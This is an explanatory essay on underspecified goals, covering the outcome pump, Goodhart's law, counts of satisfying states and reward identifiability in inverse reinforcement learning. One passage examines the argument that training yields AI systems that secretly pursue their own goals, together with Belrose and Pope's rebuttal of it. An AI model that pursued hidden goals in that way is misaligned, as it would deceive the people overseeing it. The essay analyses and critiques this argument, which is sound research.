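# Underspecified objectives: why vague goals leave so many acceptable outcomes, and what follows for judging and directing AI systems

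## What is an underspecified objective?

An objective, or goal, is whatever people tell or train a system to achieve. It is underspecified when it leaves open things its author cares about, so that many outcomes count as success but the author wanted only some of them. Almost every everyday request is underspecified. Someone who hears "clear the desk" does not throw the contracts in the bin, because people fill in most of what a request leaves out. A machine that searches for ways to meet a goal may not fill those gaps the same way, so the problem matters to researchers in artificial intelligence (AI). Economists and philosophers of language had already met it in their own fields.

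The gap is widest in a thought experiment from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). It involves an "outcome pump", a device with a tiny time machine inside that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. The device has no mind and takes no instructions in English, but the user can set a different chance of a reset for each outcome. With a 99% chance of a reset on heads and 1% on tails, a fair coin comes up tails 99 times for every time it comes up heads.

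Now a fire traps the user's elderly mother in a building, and the user, who is in a wheelchair, cannot go in after her. The user holds up a photograph so that the pump's scanners can identify her, and sets the pump to make a reset less likely the further she gets from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, moving it rapidly away from the centre, as the setting required. Yudkowsky adds that if the user had ruled out explosions, the mother might have fallen from a second-storey window and broken her neck.

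Each new patch rules out one more disaster that somebody has already thought of. The user wanted her alive, but also unburned and not terrified, and would let the family dog die to save her but would prefer that the dog live too. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it contains all of human morality, whose shortest complete description is finite but long. In a May 2024 note, he added that he was writing about how much information human values contain, not claiming that a very capable machine would fail to understand them.

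This strong conclusion depends on how hard the pump pushes. A setting that favours distant outcomes by 99 to 1 can shift the odds by a factor of 99 at most. If an explosion started out 10,000 times less likely than a rescue by firefighters, the rescue would still be about a hundred times more likely. The disaster becomes the likely result only if the setting is steep enough to outweigh the ordinary odds. The story does show, more modestly, that "far from the centre of the building" was a true description of both what the user wanted and many things the user dreaded.

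### The forms a goal can take

The user of the pump supplied a score. Goals can also be conditions or rankings. Running a marathon, an example from *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026), can illustrate all three.

In classical planning, the branch of AI that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a desired state, a goal is a condition that each state either meets or fails, such as "the runner has finished the Boston marathon." An objective can also be a ranking, which carries more information. For example, finishing in under four hours is better than finishing more slowly, and either is better than dropping out. In reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and error), the standard objective is a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or step. Training pushes the system towards the largest total.

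Rewards are easy to get subtly wrong. Suppose a runner earns a point every day she beats the previous day's time. She can collect points indefinitely by alternating slow and fast days. Abel and Ho use this case to explain a result from 1999. A bonus of this sort is sure to leave the best behaviour unchanged only if it is the difference between two levels, so that slipping back loses as many points as improving gained. A runner who got thirty seconds faster and then thirty seconds slower would then gain no points overall.

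Abel and Ho's larger point is that a goal's form is separate from its meaning. They take the meaning of a reward function to be the preference it induces over policies, where a policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. The numbers have no meaning of their own. If three outcomes have utilities of 0, 1 and 4, then doubling each number and adding ten gives 10, 12 and 18, which express the same preference. Abel and Ho suggest that "eat out less" and "cook at home more" also pick out roughly the same behaviour, though the second is easier to plan from. The match is only rough because someone could eat out less by having cold cereal at home, without cooking more.

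Some goals cannot be expressed in some forms. Suppose a robot passes two doors on its nightly round, and its owner is happy if it locks both or leaves both unlocked, but unhappy with any mixture. Let the reward depend only on the current door and what the robot does there. The robot earns $a$ for locking the first door and $a'$ for leaving it unlocked, and $b$ and $b'$ for the same actions at the second. The two acceptable policies earn $a+b$ and $a'+b'$, and the two unacceptable ones earn $a+b'$ and $a'+b$. Both pairs have the same total, so whatever numbers the owner picks, the acceptable policies cannot both earn more than the unacceptable ones. This is a small instance of a 2021 theorem reported by Abel and Ho, which shows that for some sets of acceptable policies, no reward function without memory separates the acceptable from the unacceptable. An owner limited to such rewards cannot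 fully specify such a goal, even if she knows exactly what she wants.

All three forms yield what will here be called a satisfying set: all the states of the world in which the goal counts as achieved. For a condition $g$ it is simply

$$S_g = \{\, s : g(s) \text{ is true} \,\}.$$

For a ranking or a score $M$, somebody has to choose a level $c$ that counts as good enough, and the satisfying set is then $\{\, s : M(s) \ge c \,\}$. $W$ is the set of states that the author of the goal would accept on seeing them in full. A goal is underspecified when its satisfying set contains states outside $W$ because the goal does not depend on some feature the author cares about. A feature is any respect in which states can differ, such as whether a vase is broken. An omitted feature is one that the author cares about but the goal does not mention, such as the mother's survival in the burning building.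 Each feature that the goal does not constrain multiplies the number of states in the satisfying set.

### Vague, ambiguous, misspecified

People often use "vague" for several different faults in a goal, and a single request can have all of them. For example, a traveller might tell a booking program, "Find me a cheap room near the bank."

The request is ambiguous, since "bank" could mean a riverbank or a financial institution, but one question would settle which she meant. It is also vague, because "cheap" and "near" have no sharp boundaries. A room at £40 is cheap and one at £400 is not, but at £85 competent speakers hesitate, and knowing more about the room would not help them. Replacing the vague words with numbers, as in "under £80 a night, within 500 metres of the river", removes the borderline cases that matter.

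The repaired request is still underspecified, because a room above a nightclub satisfies it, and so does a room on the wrong date. A precise goal makes clear which outcomes satisfy it, but it can still leave open nearly everything that matters, so some of those outcomes may not be what the traveller wants.

A misspecified objective ranks some outcomes wrongly. Suppose the program sorts rooms by price, using the advertised nightly rate. It ranks a £50 room with a £40 cleaning fee above a £70 room with no fee, although a guest staying one night would pay £90 for the first.

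Underspecification and misspecification are hard to tell apart once a goal becomes a score. If the program ranks rooms by total price and ignores noise, a £69 room over the nightclub beats a quiet one at £70, though the traveller would never give up quiet to save a pound. A condition that omits noise lets in bad rooms among the good ones, whereas leaving it out of a score can put a bad room at the top of the list, where an optimizer will choose it.

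### Why people say less than they want

Work on the language of desire suggests that underspecification is more than carelessness, and that asking people to say what they mean would not cure it. A true report of a desire can cover more cases than the desire does. In 2013 the philosopher Delia Graff Fara discussed a woman, Fiona, who wants to catch a fish. That report is true, but catching a poisoned minnow would not satisfy her, because she wants a fish that is edible and big enough for a meal.

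Critics, including the philosopher David Braun, dispute such intuitions about when a person has got what she wanted. In *Getting what you want*, Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019) therefore defend a similar claim without relying on those intuitions, starting instead from what people are disposed to do. Millie, eating a biscuit, says that she wants to drink some milk. The only milk in the refrigerator has gone off, so she leaves it there. If any milk-drinking would satisfy her desire, she would be disposed to do whatever she believed would result in her drinking milk, including drinking the spoiled milk. She isn't, so her desire covers only some ways of drinking milk, though it is still true that she wants to drink milk.

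Millie can say that she wants milk and that she wants fresh milk, and stand by both. Grant and Phillips-Brown use this to answer the objection that she really wants fresh milk, and that saying she wants milk was loose speech, false but useful. Speakers have to take back a loose statement when someone presses them on it. Brigitte, for example, lives just outside the Paris city limits and tells people at a party in London that she lives in Paris. If somebody presses her, she has to take it back.

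One could also object that Millie has a plain desire for milk, but a second desire not to be ill outweighs it. Which account is right matters a good deal to philosophers of mind but very little to anyone passing her words to a machine, since on either account the sentence "Millie drinks milk" leaves out something that governs her behaviour. Even an honest speaker who knows her own mind will state a goal that too many outcomes would satisfy. This usually causes no trouble, because the person fetching the milk would not bring back a sour carton.

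### Goodhart's law

Omitting a feature from a goal often does no harm because the feature goes along with those the goal mentions. For example, the goal of getting people out of a burning building doesn't mention keeping them alive, but most people who leave a burning building are alive. Anyone who uses a proxy, a simpler measure standing in for everything they care about, relies on this kind of link. Such links can fail, as central bankers found in the 1970s.

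Countries wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so they adopted targets for the amount of money in the economy. That amount can be measured in several ways, and each country picked the measure that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Oil prices and a property boom and bust explained some of it, but the British economist Charles Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures countries had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that July, he offered a "law" that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia published his conference papers in 1976. He says he meant the remark as a joke and had only limited observation behind it.

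Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that these regularities were real but depended on the institutions in place when economists collected the figures. A new target changes what banks and their customers have reason to do, so the old figures no longer describe their behavior.

The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," came later. Goodhart credits it to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose 1997 article *‘Improving ratings’* was about audits of British universities. McIntyre (2000) notes that she was following the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin. Her version is broader than Goodhart's, and dropping his "tend to" makes a tendency sound like a certainty.

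That breadth hides several mechanisms, four of which Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*. They consider a regulator who has a true goal $G$ but can only measure a proxy $M$, and who permits only the states where $M(s) \ge c$. These states form a satisfying set as defined above.

- Regressional: choosing states for a high $M$ also chooses for the error in $M$, so the chosen states are on average worse than their scores.
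- Extremal: pushing $M$ to extreme values carries the world into a region where $M$ and $G$ no longer go together as they did in the data.
- Causal: the regulator's own intervention breaks the link, as when somebody picks a windy site and builds so many windmills there that the wind drops.
- Adversarial: other people with goals of their own exploit the proxy, as in the perhaps legendary story of colonial India, where a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed cobras.

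Only some of this comes from omitted features. The regressional effect needs only a noisy measurement. If $G$ and the error are independent and each is normally distributed around zero with the same spread, a state that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2, even if no feature was omitted. Manheim and Garrabrant treat omission as a separate case, in which the goal depends on the metric and also on a factor $X$ that the regulator has ignored. If $X$ varies just as the regulator expected the error to vary, it acts as extra noise and makes the regressional effect worse. If it varies in some other way, the result is the extremal effect, in which the regulator's simplified model held well enough over the ordinary range but selection pushes the world out of that range. The mother's survival was a factor of this second sort, because it went along with being outside the building over ordinary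 distances but not at the speeds an explosion produces.

The causal effect can arise even when the regulator understands every relationship correctly, so listing more features may not prevent it. The cobra bounty is a mixed case. Other people did the damage, but they could do so because the offer covered any dead cobra, wherever it had hatched. Manheim and Garrabrant give simple models of the four mechanisms but no data on how often each occurs, and they add that the four often occur together.

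## How many states satisfy a vague goal?

The example of the traveller who wanted a cheap room can show how quickly a satisfying set grows. Suppose her booking program describes every possible result with 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether the room has a double bed and whether it is quiet. Assume for now that any combination can occur. Each feature doubles the number of combinations, so there are $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, possible states.

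She asks for a double bed, a price under £80 a night and a location within 500 metres of the river. Each clause fixes one feature and rules out half of the states that the other clauses allow. If there are $n$ features and the goal fixes $k$ of them, the remaining $n-k$ can take either value, so the number of satisfying states is

$$|S_g| = 2^{\,n-k}.$$

Here that is $2^{17}$, or 131,072.

Now suppose she will accept a room only if 12 features are right. She included three of them in her request. The nine she left out include the right date, quiet, a door that locks, walls that are not red (she cannot sleep in a red room), and no other guest losing a room because of her. She does not mind about the remaining eight features, such as whether the room number is even, so she would accept $2^8$, or 256, states. All 256 satisfy her request, but she would accept only one in every 512 of the states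 that satisfy it.

If $m$ is the number of features she cares about, the wanted share of the satisfying set is

$$\frac{2^{\,n-m}}{2^{\,n-k}} = 2^{-(m-k)}.$$

The total number of features, $n$, cancels out, so the share of satisfying states that she wants depends only on how many features she cares about but did not mention. Each such feature halves the share. If the program described each result with 40 features, there would be more than a trillion states and about 137 billion of them would satisfy her request, but she would still want one in 512 of those.

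Each halving of the possible states counts as one bit, so a goal that leaves a fraction $f$ of all states specifies $\log_2(1/f)$ bits. Her full wish specifies twelve bits, but her request specifies only three, leaving out nine. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) applies the same logarithm to results, with $f$ as the fraction of states at least as good as the one a system achieved.

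An extra clause always adds precision, but it does not always help.

| Goal | Satisfying states | Wanted states among them | Share wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double bed, under £80, near the river | 131,072 | 256 | 1 in 512 |
| The same, and quiet | 65,536 | 256 | 1 in 256 |
| The same three clauses, and an even room number | 65,536 | 128 | 1 in 512 |
| All 12 features she cares about | 256 | 256 | all |

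Asking for an even room number makes the goal one bit more precise but no closer to what she wants, because it rules out the same proportion of good rooms as bad ones.

These figures are strict because they assume that one wrong feature spoils a room. If she could tolerate an error in any one of the nine omitted features, 10 combinations in every 512 would be acceptable, or about one in 51. If she could tolerate two errors, about one in 11 would be acceptable.

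### Clauses that remove more or less than half

A clause halves the set only when it fixes a yes-or-no feature that is independent of the others. Other clauses can remove more or less than half, as in an example that Yudkowsky's *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* (2008) adapts from Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning*. The example describes a day's weather by its sky (sunny, cloudy or rainy), air (warm or cold), humidity (normal or high) and wind (strong or weak), which makes $3 \times 2 \times 2 \times 2 = 24$ kinds of day. The clause "warm" leaves 12 of them, "sunny" leaves 8, and "sunny or warm" leaves 16.

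"Sunny or warm" also can't be written as a goal by fixing some features and leaving the rest open. Only 108 goals for these 24 days can be written that way, but any set of days could be somebody's goal, and there are $2^{24}$, or 16,777,216, sets. The traveller's preferences are probably less tidy than a list of 12 requirements, too. For example, she might take a room on a noisy street if it had thick windows.

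Correlation between features also changes the count. Suppose quiet, clean air and darkness at night all depend on whether the room faces the main road, so that a room has all three or none. She cares about all three but mentioned none of them. The three features now combine in two ways instead of eight, which cuts the satisfying set from 131,072 states to 32,768. The 256 wanted states are all still possible, so their share rises to one in 128. If she then adds "quiet", the room must also have clean air and darkness at night, and the share rises to one in 64. If the features were independent, she would have to specify all three to reach that share.

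Correlation can also work against her. If every room under £80 faces the road, then every room that satisfies her request is noisy, and she wants none of them.

Correlated features also make the number of states unclear. An object's mass follows from its density and volume, so listing all three as separate features counts combinations that cannot exist. *Superexponential Conceptspace* concedes that a space with a dimension for every possible attribute may be too poorly defined to have a size.

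### Why the count depends on the description

The booking program records the walls as "red" or "not red". A more detailed program might list ten colours, red and nine others. If every combination still counts equally, she can sleep beside the walls in nine tenths of the states, up from half. The share of satisfying states that she wants therefore rises from one in 512 to about one in 284. For a traveller who could sleep only in a red room, the same change would lower the share to one in 2,560. Both shares change only because the program lists more colours, since the rooms and the travellers' preferences stay the same.

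Measured quantities cause the same trouble. If all the rooms lie within a kilometre of the station, the clause "within 500 metres of the station" covers half the range of distances but only a quarter of the area. One half and one quarter are also two of the three answers in Bertrand's paradox, which the forum post *Counting arguments in AI safety* uses as a warning about counts of this sort. The paradox concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle (a straight line joining two points on the circle) is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle.

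The chord is longer than the triangle's side whenever its midpoint lies within half a radius of the centre. If every distance of the midpoint from the centre is equally likely, the probability of this is 1/2. If every position of the midpoint inside the circle is equally likely, it is 1/4. If each end of the chord is equally likely to fall anywhere on the circle, it is 1/3, because when the triangle is turned to put one corner at the first end, the second end must land on the third of the circle between the other two corners. All three methods treat the possibilities evenly, so the word "random" is not enough to determine which one to use.

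The list of features has no natural end either. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask what it would mean for a mouse in a maze to have the goal of eating cheese. The mouse might want this piece or any piece, and might want to eat it now or only claim it for later. They find no general way to tell a goal made of $n$ propositions from one made of $n+1$. They are writing about attributing goals to systems, but the problem also applies to the traveller's 12 features. Someone who questioned her for another hour might find 15, and the share would fall to one in 4,096.

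Sometimes the number of possible states is infinite. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* gives the example of searching for the shortest program that performs some task. The search space contains every possible program, so there is no finite total to divide by. Limiting program length gives a total, but raising the limit makes the target look narrower without making the search harder.

### Two ways to repair the count

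*Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization* (2022), a progress report, raises a problem with calling a target "narrow". An arbitrary space of possible states has no standard notion of size, and the natural substitute is probability. But if the booking program works well, the traveller will very probably get a cheap room with a double bed near the river, so her target is large when measured by probability.

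One fix is to ask how probable the target would be by default, with nothing steering towards it. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) explains how this differs from counting outcomes. By counting, reaching the second best of eight outcomes is worth two bits, because two of the eight are at least as good. If we use default probabilities instead, two bits means there was a one in four chance of doing at least that well anyway. This solves the problem with the walls, because the nine new colours divide up the probability that "not red" already had.

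It can also change the numbers greatly. Suppose that among rooms meeting the traveller's request, each of the nine omitted features is right nine times in ten, independently of the others. Then $0.9^9$, or about 39%, of the rooms she might ordinarily get are acceptable. The plain count gave 0.2% because it treats, for example, rooms without locks as just as common as rooms with them.

This repair requires knowing the default. *Optimisation Measures* (2023), a follow-up post, describes the default as either the state of affairs before anyone optimizes or the state of affairs in an imagined world where nobody does. These can differ. The traveller has no room before she opens the program, but without the program she might have phoned a friend who lives by the river. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objects that finding the right default is the entire problem. A taco is easier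 to get in Berkeley than in a desert, but anyone who can put that into a probability distribution has already worked out what makes some outcomes harder to reach than others. The four researchers also doubt that the default is always well defined. They find it clearest when one is unsure whether an optimizer is present, because one can then use the probabilities that hold if there is none.

The other repair is to count only the differences that somebody cares about. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky imagines a switch, in an unknown position, that will either save the world or destroy it. Forcing it to the safe position removes one bit of uncertainty about the switch. By the second law of thermodynamics, that bit must go somewhere, perhaps into a photon of waste heat. The set of possible states therefore hasn't shrunk if we count every physical difference, but it has if we care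 about the switch and ignore the photon.

In the traveller's case, this means dropping the eight features she doesn't mind about. That leaves 4,096 states, of which 512 satisfy her request. She wants one of those 512, the same share as before. It also means counting the nine colours other than red as a single option, because she doesn't distinguish between them, and this brings the share back to one in 512.

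But the merging has to stop somewhere. She ultimately cares only about whether the room is acceptable, and if that were the only feature described, there would be just two states, and half of them would be acceptable. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, raise this difficulty against the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. They point out that one can give any event a 50% chance by lumping outcomes together, since either it happens or it doesn't.

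Default probabilities seem to be the better fix for estimating how often a vague goal will go wrong. Counting the differences that matter is more useful for working out how much a request omits, but it requires a list of everything the person making the request cares about, and the lack of such a list is usually why the goal was vague.

### Plans and whole histories

A goal can leave open how a system reaches a result as well as what the result is. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) represent a goal as the set of states that satisfy it. Such a goal does not constrain the route unless the states include some record of it. The traveller could end up in the same room by two routes, one of which involved cancelling a stranger's reservation and then finding the stranger another room.

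*Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization* includes the route by assigning probabilities to whole histories, each of which gives one state for each moment. With 20 features and ten moments there are $2^{20 \times 10}$ histories, or about $1.6 \times 10^{60}$. The traveller's request fixes three features at the last moment, which leaves $2^{197}$ histories. If she cared only about the last moment, she would still want one in 512 of these. If she also wants no other guest to be without a room because of her at any of the nine earlier moments, that adds nine omitted features, one for each of those moments, and the share falls to one in 262,144.

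Most of these histories are absurd, with walls that change colour from one moment to the next. The four researchers accept this and rely on the probabilities to exclude them. Counting plans instead avoids some of these absurd cases, because a plan contains only actions the system can take. If the system can take any of four actions at each of ten steps, it has $4^{10}$ plans, which is again 1,048,576.

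There are far more policies, because a policy must give an action for every state the program might reach. With four actions and 1,048,576 states, there are $4^{1{,}048{,}576}$ policies, a number more than 600,000 digits long. The program reaches at most ten of those states in any one run, so vast numbers of policies lead to the same booking and differ only in what the program would have done in the other states.

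### Why a large satisfying set can be harmless

A goal can be harmless even if an enormous number of states satisfy it. If the program used 40 features and the traveller's request fixed all 12 that she cared about, 268,435,456 states would satisfy the request, and she would be equally happy with any of them.

A small target is also not necessarily hard to hit. Another commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* compares two tasks that each call for ten million binary digits. In the first, no two neighbouring digits may differ, so the only correct answers are all zeros and all ones. In the second, the digits must form a music file that sounds good. The second task has far more acceptable answers, but it is much harder than the first, which a few lines of code can solve. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy because people see the short solution at once. Someone who could only try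 random strings and learn whether each was right would find the song easier. The size of a target predicts how difficult it is to hit by blind search, but most useful searches are not blind.

In biology, too, the fraction of possible outcomes that have some property can differ from the chance of getting one of them. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, SE Gyges compares counting arguments about AI to the creationist argument that life must have had a designer because very few of the possible arrangements of a protein or a strand of DNA work. The creationist argument fails because evolution does not draw arrangements at random. *Counting arguments in AI safety* similarly suggests that, of all the DNA sequences that would produce a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny fraction would give it legs, yet evolution readily produces legs.

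Belrose and Pope argue against the claim that training will probably produce AI systems that secretly pursue their own goals. That claim rests on the idea that more such systems than honest ones would do well in training. They apply the same reasoning to an experiment by Caballero and colleagues, in which a neural network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign a sum to every pair has about 430 million digits. Requiring the right answer on all 992 examples removes only about 4,300 of those digits. Nearly all the remaining assignments are wrong about almost every other pair. If training were equally likely to produce any of them, the network would almost never add correctly outside its examples, but it learned to do so.

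The bad solutions were also reachable. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for failing on examples held back from training. These networks were nearly perfect on the training examples but scored below 53% on the held-back ones, where guessing would give 50%. They were close to a network from ordinary training that scored 98.5%.

This is strong evidence against inferring that an outcome is likely because there are many ways to reach it. It is weaker evidence that, for any given goal, training will favour the good outcomes among those that satisfy it. In a reply to a critic, *Counting arguments in AI safety* allows that counts give some evidence, but less the further they are from how people actually train the systems. Addition is also a favourable case, because one simple rule fits the 992 examples and gives the right answer everywhere else. A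 request for a cheap room near the river gives no similar reason to expect a quiet one.

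## Why do examples and feedback not settle which goal was meant?

The traveller could let the booking program work out what she cares about from her past choices, instead of listing everything herself. Suppose all ten rooms she has booked were quiet, on an upper floor and at the back of the building. Those bookings fit "she wants quiet", "she wants to be high up" and "she wants to be away from the street" equally well. An eleventh booking of the same kind would not help the program choose between them, because that room would also have all three features.

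A satisfying set contains states of the world, but the set that matters here contains objectives. If $D$ is all the evidence a system has about what somebody wants, the candidates are

$$C_D = \{\, R : R \text{ fits } D \,\},$$

where each $R$ is a reward function. New evidence shrinks this set only if some of the candidates are incompatible with it.

### Rewards that explain any behaviour

The program's task is an instance of inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring a reward function from behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning does the reverse, producing behaviour from a given reward function. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* traces the inverse problem to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell.

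Ng and Russell considered a person who behaves optimally, meaning that in every state the action she takes has an expected long-run total reward at least as high as that of any other action. Each comparison gives an inequality, and a reward function fits her behaviour if it satisfies all of them. A reward of zero everywhere always fits, because every action then has a total of zero and each inequality becomes $0 \ge 0$. Any behaviour is optimal under that reward, so the ten bookings are consistent with a traveller who has no preferences.

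In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) call both this kind of ambiguity and the choice of units for the rewards representational. No observation can remove representational ambiguity, but they regard it as superficial.

Amin and Singh focus on reward functions that produce the same behaviour in the observed environment but different behaviour elsewhere. Observing the person in other environments can separate these. If a traveller has always booked quiet rooms on high floors, her next booking in a town where the quiet rooms are all on the ground floor will show whether she wanted quiet or height. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who could freely choose how actions lead from state to state would need only a small number of such experiments to recover the reward function, apart from its units. The proof excludes people who are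 truly indifferent, since they might behave like someone with preferences.

A short count shows how much a single environment leaves open. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider a person who sometimes takes inferior actions, but takes them less often the worse they are. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, her reward function consists of $nk$ numbers. Someone who watches her for long enough learns how often she takes each action in each state. Those frequencies add up to one in every state, so they supply only $k-1$ independent numbers per state. The number of unknowns left is

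$$nk - n(k-1) = n.$$

With 100 states and four actions, the observer learns 300 numbers and needs 400. The missing 100 correspond to the long-run value of being in each state. An observer can choose any values for these and still find a reward function that fits, because an action may be attractive either for what it brings now or for where it leads. Cao and colleagues show that observing the same preferences in a second environment, or in a person who discounts the future at a different rate, can fix the reward function up to an added constant, provided the two situations differ enough.

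### When the leftover candidates do no harm

The missing numbers may not matter. If every remaining candidate recommends the same room, the program can book it without knowing which candidate is correct. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, make this exact. Let $R^*$ be the true reward function, $f(R)$ the evidence that a reward function $R$ would generate, and $g(R)$ whatever somebody wants to compute from it, such as the best policy. The evidence is good enough for that use if, for every $R'$,

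$$f(R') = f(R^*) \implies g(R') = g(R^*).$$

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) applies a similar standard to preference data. It counts a model of preferences as identifiable if unlimited comparisons would yield a reward function that produces the same behaviour as the true one, even if the reward values differ.

Skalse and colleagues then work out which changes to a reward function each kind of evidence would fail to reveal. Two changes recur, potential shaping and redistribution. Potential shaping gives each state $s$ a level $\Phi(s)$ and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount rate. The harmless bonus in the marathon example is of this kind. Redistribution moves reward between the possible results of one action without changing the average. If a room is equally likely to have a good view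 or a bad one, rewards of 5 and 5 have the same average as 10 and 0.

| Evidence, in unlimited supply | Changes that would go unnoticed |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Anything that leaves the same actions optimal |
| Behaviour in which costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones | Shaping and redistribution |
| The exact total reward of every complete run | Shaping with a level of zero in every starting state; rewards for steps nobody can reach |
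| Noisy comparisons between complete runs | Shaping with one level shared by all starting states; rewards for steps nobody can reach |
| Noisy comparisons between fragments of runs | Rewards for impossible steps |

Noisy comparisons can reveal more than perfect ones. In the model that Skalse and colleagues use, a person comparing runs with totals $G_1$ and $G_2$ prefers the second with probability

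$$\frac{e^{\beta G_2}}{e^{\beta G_1} + e^{\beta G_2}},$$

where a higher $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. With $\beta = 1$, she picks the better run 73% of the time if it is ahead by one point and 95% of the time if it is ahead by three. Her error rate therefore shows how much better it is. A person who never erred would pick the better run every time in both cases, so her choices would give only the order.

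Knowing how someone ranks the outcomes is not enough to determine their best choice when chance is involved. Suppose three rooms are worth 0, 1 and 4 to one traveller and 0, 3 and 4 to another, so both rank the rooms the same way. Each can take the middle room or an even chance of the best or the worst. The gamble is worth 2 on average to both, so the first traveller should gamble and the second should take the middle room.

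Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of evidence, apart from noiseless comparisons, are enough to compute an optimal policy in the environment the evidence came from. This qualifies the claim that rewards are unidentifiable, because the system may still do exactly the right thing when infinitely many candidate rewards remain.

The guarantee can disappear as soon as the environment changes. Suppose the traveller values any room at 5 and does not care about the view. In the town where the program learns from her bookings, half the rooms have a good view. The program could settle on a reward of $5+x$ for a good view and $5-x$ for a bad one, since the average is 5 whatever $x$ is. In the next town, 60% of rooms have a good view, and the average becomes

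$$0.6(5+x) + 0.4(5-x) = 5 + 0.2x.$$

If $x$ were $-500$, the program would now value a room at $-95$ and refuse to book one. More bookings from the first town would never have corrected $x$. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever an action's results have different probabilities in the two environments, the learned reward can take any average value in the new one. The result assumes that rewards can vary with an action's outcome, and it applies to any evidence, including observed behaviour, that cannot detect reward being redistributed among those outcomes.

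### Telling a person's goals from her mistakes

All these results assume that the learner knows how the person turns her preferences into choices. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real people are rarely optimal, and rarely make mistakes in the pattern their formula requires. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could learn without that assumption.

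Suppose the traveller books the room over the nightclub. She may want quiet and have misread the advertisement, or she may like noise. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all her skill, biases and blunders. An observer who knows her policy $\pi$ perfectly can accept any pair for which $p(R) = \pi$. Some absurd pairs always pass:

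- She cares about nothing, and her planner produces $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. Call this pair $(p_\pi, 0)$.
- She gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever $\pi$ prescribes and 0 for anything else, and her planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. On this account she never makes a mistake.
- She gets a reward of $-1$ for doing whatever $\pi$ prescribes and 0 for anything else, and her planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. On this account she does nothing but make mistakes.

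The trick behind the last pair works on any explanation. Define $-p$ as the planner that reverses the sign of a reward function before applying $p$. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R) = \pi.$$

Suppose she wants quiet and sometimes misreads advertisements. The explanation that she hates quiet and is very bad at avoiding it would predict exactly the same bookings. Moving her to another town would not show which explanation is right this time, because both predict the same bookings there too.

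The usual remedy when many explanations fit is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. Take the simplest pair $(p, R)$ that fits her behaviour. A short program can apply $p$ to $R$ to obtain $\pi$, and another can turn $\pi$ into a planner that ignores its input. Writing $K$ for complexity,

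$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(p, R) + c,$$

where $c$ covers the length of those two extra programs. The account on which she cares about nothing is thus almost as simple as the simplest account there is. The other two absurd accounts are equally cheap to build, and reversing the true account takes little more than a pair of minus signs.

The proof shows that simplicity does not rule out the absurd accounts. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the correct account is considerably more complex than the absurd ones, so a preference for simplicity would favour those. They argue that a sensible account of a person has to record in great detail how biased she is, and in what ways. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would need the size of the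 effect for each. Judgements about which choices are rational also vary between cultures, and one person may change her mind about them. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) restates the conjecture as a claim that the reward and planner together contain strictly more information than the policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann use a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show how large the loss could be for a machine that knows nothing about the true reward function. Whatever the machine does, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best policy by at least half of the largest possible shortfall. This is a worst-case bound and does not show that such a case is likely.

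The argument about simplicity has a weak point, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the correct account of a person is the single character "0" and every alternative takes millions of characters. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss this problem and limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short, but nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable in general. A language designed to favor the correct account does not seem very useful, though, since its designer would already need to know that account.

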